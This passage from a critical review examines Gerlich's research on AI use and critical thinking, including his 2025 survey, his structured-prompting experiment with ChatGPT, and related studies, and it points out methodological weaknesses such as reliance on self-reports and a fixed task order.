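He concluded that the study is not reliable evidence that AI use causes critical thinking to decline. Gerlich does not appear to have replied publicly, but he had already named self-reporting and possible sample bias as limitations in the article.

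The published questionnaire supports Pookins's criticism about self-reporting and, at least partly, his criticism about overlap. The overlap is the more serious problem because it could have created some of the correlation that Gerlich set out to explain. The unrepresentative sample matters most for claims about the UK population. A link between AI use and critical thinking could still exist in a sample with many doctorate holders, though its size might be quite different in other groups.

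### A similar survey of students

Other researchers have since found a similar pattern with better questionnaires. For *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. They kept 299 of the 392 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks, gave patterned answers or did not finish.

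They measured how far students trusted generative AI and how routinely they used it for coursework, along with three habits of thought. Students who used AI more reported less of each:

| Habit | Standardised link with routine AI use |
|---|---|
| Reflection (noticing gaps in one's own understanding) | −0.66 |
| Need for understanding (wanting to know why something works) | −0.21 |
| Critical thinking (being open to other views and sceptical of claims) | −0.41 |

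The figure for critical thinking is fairly close to the lower of Gerlich's two correlations. Students who trusted AI more also used it more (0.64), which fits his idea that trust leads people to hand over more of their thinking to it.

Choudhuri and colleagues adapted questions that earlier researchers had tested, and checked statistically that their scales measured different things. All the scales passed, although reflection's overlap with AI use (0.81) and trust (0.84) was near the limit of 0.90. Gerlich reports no such check. Choudhuri and colleagues' tables also contain errors. For example, the estimate for need for understanding is negative, but its printed confidence interval is positive.

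Students further into their degrees were no better protected than beginners, and neither were those with more experience of AI. This agrees with Gerlich's regression, in which education barely changed the link between AI use and critical thinking, though it may seem to contradict his view of education. Students who were confident with computers, enjoyed technology and tolerated risk used AI more and reported weaker thinking habits.

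This is useful support for Gerlich's correlation because it comes from a different team, country and questionnaire. It does not establish cause, because Choudhuri and colleagues also relied on self-reports from a single point in time, and they describe their findings as associations.

*Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that included a short reasoning test, had more mixed results. How people used AI, and whether they stayed mentally engaged, seemed to matter more than whether they used it. Less patience with difficult problems may have been a more important warning sign than AI use alone. The sample was small and mostly students, and the few test questions covered only a small part of critical thinking.

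## The prompting experiment and his public advice on using AI

Gerlich then ran the kind of experiment he had recommended in the 2025 survey. The journal *Data* published it on 30 October 2025 as *From Offloading to Engagement*. In it, 150 people in Germany, Switzerland and the UK answered the question "What are the advantages and disadvantages of democracy?" three times. They answered without AI, then with ChatGPT used however they liked, and also with ChatGPT after training in structured prompting, a fixed sequence of steps that makes users think before, during and after they consult an AI model. This produced 450 answers, and Gerlich added a benchmark that ChatGPT wrote by itself.

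He recruited 50 people in each country through university mailing lists, professional workshops and public events about AI. They ranged from secondary-school students to working professionals, and each completed all three tasks in one supervised session of 60 to 75 minutes.

The experiment has a big advantage over the survey because participants did not rate their own critical thinking. Instead, three experts with doctorates in political science or education scored the answers without knowing how the participants had produced them.

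### The five steps

Structured prompting limits what people may ask ChatGPT at each stage. Someone answering the democracy question might go through the steps like this:

1. Initial reflection: before using ChatGPT, they note their own first ideas, perhaps that voters can remove a bad government but that elections encourage short-term thinking.
2. Targeted research: they ask ChatGPT only for facts, such as how turnout in Swiss referendums has changed. Asking it for the main disadvantages of democracy would break the rules, because that is a request for the argument itself.
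3. Building the argument: they revise their first ideas in the light of these facts, without copying ChatGPT's text.
4. Critical review: they give ChatGPT the draft and ask what is missing or how an opponent might reply. It might point out that a majority can vote away the rights of a minority.
5. Final reflection: they decide which objections deserve an answer and revise the text themselves.

Facilitators enforced the second step by watching participants' screens and stepping in when someone asked for arguments instead of facts. They also handed out sample prompts. Most people who use ChatGPT have no such supervisor, so the method may work less well for them.

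Gerlich also switched off web browsing, so ChatGPT could answer factual questions only from its training data. None of the five steps involves checking those answers elsewhere.

### The scores

The experts scored each answer from 1 to 6 on five criteria: clarity, logic, depth and evidence, counterarguments, and originality. Totals could therefore range from 5 to 30, although the article gives the minimum as 6.

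| How the answer was produced | Average score | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 18.35 | |
| Person with ChatGPT, no training | about 20.9 | +2.56 |
| Person with ChatGPT and structured prompting | 26.15 | +7.80 |
| ChatGPT alone | about 23 | nearly +5 |

The way people answered accounts for 43% of the variation in scores (η² = 0.43). The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 3.8 points within each condition, so people scored about two standard deviations higher with structured prompting than alone. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large. A gain this large within about an hour is a good reason to look for other explanations.

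According to the article's abstract, AI use without training does not improve the quality of reasoning. But the scores of untrained participants rose by a statistically significant 14%. In a news item about the experiment, SBS Swiss Business School (2025) went further and said that unguided use often weakens people's reasoning. Participants may well have thought less while producing better text, but the experts scored only the text.

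The main difficulty in interpreting the scores is that a high score does not show that a person has thought critically. ChatGPT's own answer, which involved no human reasoning, scored higher than the average for untrained people who used it. The trained participants had also asked ChatGPT for counterarguments, which earned points under one of the five headings. To find out whether structured prompting improves people's own thinking, Gerlich would have needed to have participants answer a new question afterwards without ChatGPT.

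The benchmark also seems to consist of a single ChatGPT answer, which makes it weaker than it looks. The degrees of freedom in the main statistical test imply 451 answers, one more than the participants wrote. Gerlich suggests that ChatGPT's lead over people working alone was not significant because its outputs varied more, but a single output has no variation to measure. His discussion says that ChatGPT alone scored significantly lower than people using structured prompting, while his results section reports no significant difference. The results section is more believable, because one answer is not enough to estimate an average reliably.

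The article calls the model "ChatGPT (version 4.0)", which probably means GPT-4 (2023) or GPT-4o (2024). OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the article appeared. A newer model would probably write a better answer without structured prompting. That would raise the scores of people who copy the answer and could shrink the measured advantage of structured prompting.

### Practice on a repeated question

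Gerlich gives two incompatible accounts of the order of the tasks. He says he counterbalanced it, meaning that different people did the tasks in different orders so that practice would not favour any one condition. A few sentences later, he says everyone answered first without AI, then with ChatGPT but no training, and finally with structured prompting.

The second account is probably right. The interviews followed the guided task, which Gerlich calls the final condition, and one participant said that "by the third round" they had learned to use ChatGPT to test their own ideas.

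If the order was fixed, practice could explain part of the improvement. A person who thinks of two advantages of democracy in the first round can reuse them in the second and add a third. By the last round, they have written two drafts and seen ChatGPT's answer to the same question, so they would probably do better even without training.

Practice probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, though. People usually improve most at the beginning, but here the average rose by 2.56 points in the second condition and by another 5.24 in the third. Training, extra supervision and ChatGPT's comments on the draft could all have contributed to the larger rise, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

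Counterbalancing would not have solved the problem completely either, because someone who has learned structured prompting can't forget it before the untrained task. Separate groups would have worked better. Kosmyna and colleagues used them in their 2025 MIT study of brain activity during essay writing, which *From Offloading to Engagement* cites as a model for its own design. Another solution would be to have one group answer the question three times without AI, to measure the effect of practice alone.

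### Offloading and reflection

Gerlich concludes that structured prompting reduced cognitive offloading, but the article has no separate offloading scores for the three conditions. Participants filled in one questionnaire after finishing all the tasks. They rated statements such as "I let the AI tool do most of the thinking for me", without saying which task they meant. They also answered a question about which condition they had offloaded most in, but Gerlich doesn't report the answers.

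An appendix suggests that he used each person's single set of ratings three times, once for each condition. His test of whether the spread of the ratings differed between conditions gave F = 0.000 and p = 1.000 for both offloading and reflective engagement (how deeply people felt they had thought). Copying the same numbers into every condition would produce this result. He also published a correlation of 0.0078 with a p-value of 0.87, which fits 450 entries (150 people counted three times) better than 150, where p would be about 0.92.

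This is a serious problem for the article's explanation of why structured prompting works. Gerlich reports that structured prompting increased reflective engagement (a coefficient of 0.84), which in turn raised the experts' scores (1.12). If the engagement ratings were the same in every condition, the first effect should be zero. Counting each person three times would also make the links between the questionnaire and other variables look more certain than they are.

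The article also has two conflicting accounts of the regression that predicts the scores. In one, reflective engagement is a significant predictor and age is not, while the other has the reverse.

Participants who reported more offloading in the questionnaire also tended to report less reflection (a correlation of −0.66), have less education (−0.62) and write somewhat weaker answers (−0.32). As in the 2025 survey, these correlations do not show which came first.

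Gerlich also interviewed 30 participants, and their comments make his explanation more plausible than the questionnaire does. A British participant had meant to use ChatGPT only to check facts but said, "I just kept the whole thing". A Swiss participant compared using AI without guidance to eating fast food, and using it with guidance to cooking, which takes more effort.

He is less convincing about what he calls the "illusion of non-offloading", in which people hand over their thinking without noticing. His main example is a professor who denied offloading anything and then critically evaluated ChatGPT's answer. Gerlich sees this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But someone who evaluates an answer critically may be right that they have not offloaded their judgement.

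### Who gained most

SBS advertised improvements "of up to 60%". The average improvement from working alone to structured prompting was 42.5%, and the highest in the article was 58.35%, for British participants aged 14 to 18.

Gerlich says that younger people benefited most, but this depends on measuring gains as percentages. Scores for participants aged 14 to 18 in all three countries rose from 13.50 to 20.41. This was a 51% gain, but at 6.9 points it was smaller than the overall average gain of 7.8 points. The percentage is high because they started with a low score.

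His claim that structured prompting reduces differences between groups is also doubtful. The correlation between age and scores fell from 0.69 when people worked alone to 0.52 with structured prompting, but the correlation between education and scores rose from 0.47 to 0.65. The age correlation could have fallen partly because older participants scored close to the maximum of 30 points.

Other researchers can't easily check any of this because Gerlich has not made the data readily available. He says the data are part of an ongoing study.

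### An independent test of guided AI use

*Scaffolding Generative AI as a Tutor* (2026) reported less encouraging results for guidance. After a lecture on AI, 175 first-semester students wrote three exam questions with model answers, using AI as a tutor. One group had a template that covered writing prompts, improving the results, checking sources and reflecting. A second group had only the part on writing prompts, and a third had no template.

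All three groups improved on a 16-question knowledge test and rated their own critical thinking higher afterwards. Neither improvement differed significantly between the groups. The difference in critical thinking was close to significant (p = 0.060), but a follow-up analysis suggested that ratings rose less among students with the full template than among those without one. The full template also seems to have created some unnecessary mental effort. When the researchers adjusted for this, students with the full template gained somewhat more knowledge than those with no template (p = 0.032).

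Each student worked under only one condition, so practice could not favour the guided groups as it could in Gerlich's experiment. The groups started with between 53 and 63 students each, so a small benefit could have gone undetected, but one close to the size Gerlich reports probably would not have.

The two studies differ, however. The students took a knowledge test instead of writing an argument for experts to score, and even those without a template saw a demonstration of how to use the tutor effectively. They also worked in their existing classes, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, *Scaffolding Generative AI as a Tutor* is a good reason not to assume a prompting template will help in every setting.

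### His advice and the evidence for it

In interviews, Gerlich has said that the harm comes from using AI wrongly and that correct use can strengthen critical thinking. He has also said that people often spend the time AI saves them on passive consumption. In his view, schools should teach argument analysis and use problem-based learning, in which students learn a subject by working on realistic problems.

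The experiment partly supports the first claim, because the same people using the same AI model produced much better answers with structured prompting. But it does not show that using AI the wrong way does harm, because even using it without training raised scores, and Gerlich did not test whether this left anyone less able to think.

He has even less evidence that using AI correctly strengthens critical thinking, as opposed to improving a piece of writing. His earlier business school experiment tested critical thinking directly and found no significant difference.

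The claim about free time may be true, but neither the 2025 survey nor the prompting experiment measured what people do with the time they save. His advice to schools is sensible, since students who can analyse an argument are better equipped to judge one from ChatGPT, but he has not compared schools or classes that teach this way with those that don't.

In *From Offloading to Engagement*, he says schools and universities should teach students to form their own hypotheses and look for opposing views, and should neither ban AI nor simply allow it. He also wants AI products to ask questions such as "What do you think is missing here?" before people accept an answer.

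Gerlich warns companies that many courses on using AI encourage employees to hand over nearly all their thinking, and that people who only pass on AI output may make themselves easy to replace. ChatGPT's high score in the experiment fits this warning, but the score is for one answer to one general question. Gerlich acknowledges that the method still needs testing over longer periods and in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

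The 2025 survey is still important to how others present Gerlich. The podcast AI and You introduced its interview with him by citing differences the survey found between age groups. Those differences are based on how participants rated themselves.

### Other publications since 2025

SBS Swiss Business School's *SBS Publication List 2025* (2025) has six works by Gerlich, including the survey and the experiment. Another article compares how AI tools and human influencers affect what consumers buy, which continues his marketing research. Another work is about sustainable development in small and medium-sized European companies.

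He also wrote an article in German with D. Schulze, A. P. Jakobi and G. S. Schaal for *Politische Vierteljahresschrift*, a political science journal. The article is about generative AI and academic writing, particularly in political science, and its title describes this as a challenge for teaching "and beyond".

In the book chapter *Outsourcing Judgment*, Gerlich (2025) combines a study of people's unspoken anxieties about AI with one on AI use and critical thinking. He introduces the "trust paradox", the idea that a person can distrust AI and still depend on it. He suggests treating anxiety as a sign of what may be going wrong instead of dismissing it as resistance to change. This advice is useful for employers, who might learn from worried staff that an AI tool makes mistakes.

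The two studies appear to be *Public Anxieties About AI* and the 2025 survey. If so, they are weak evidence for the paradox. Gerlich did not measure both anxiety and dependence in the same group of people, so the anxious people may not be the dependent ones.

The chapter's abstract also states that the second study found frequent users of generative AI performed worse on "structured critical thinking tasks". *From Offloading to Engagement* similarly describes the 2025 survey as including "essay-based experiments" and measuring the quality of arguments. The published survey has no such tasks or essays, so these later descriptions make its evidence seem much stronger than it is.
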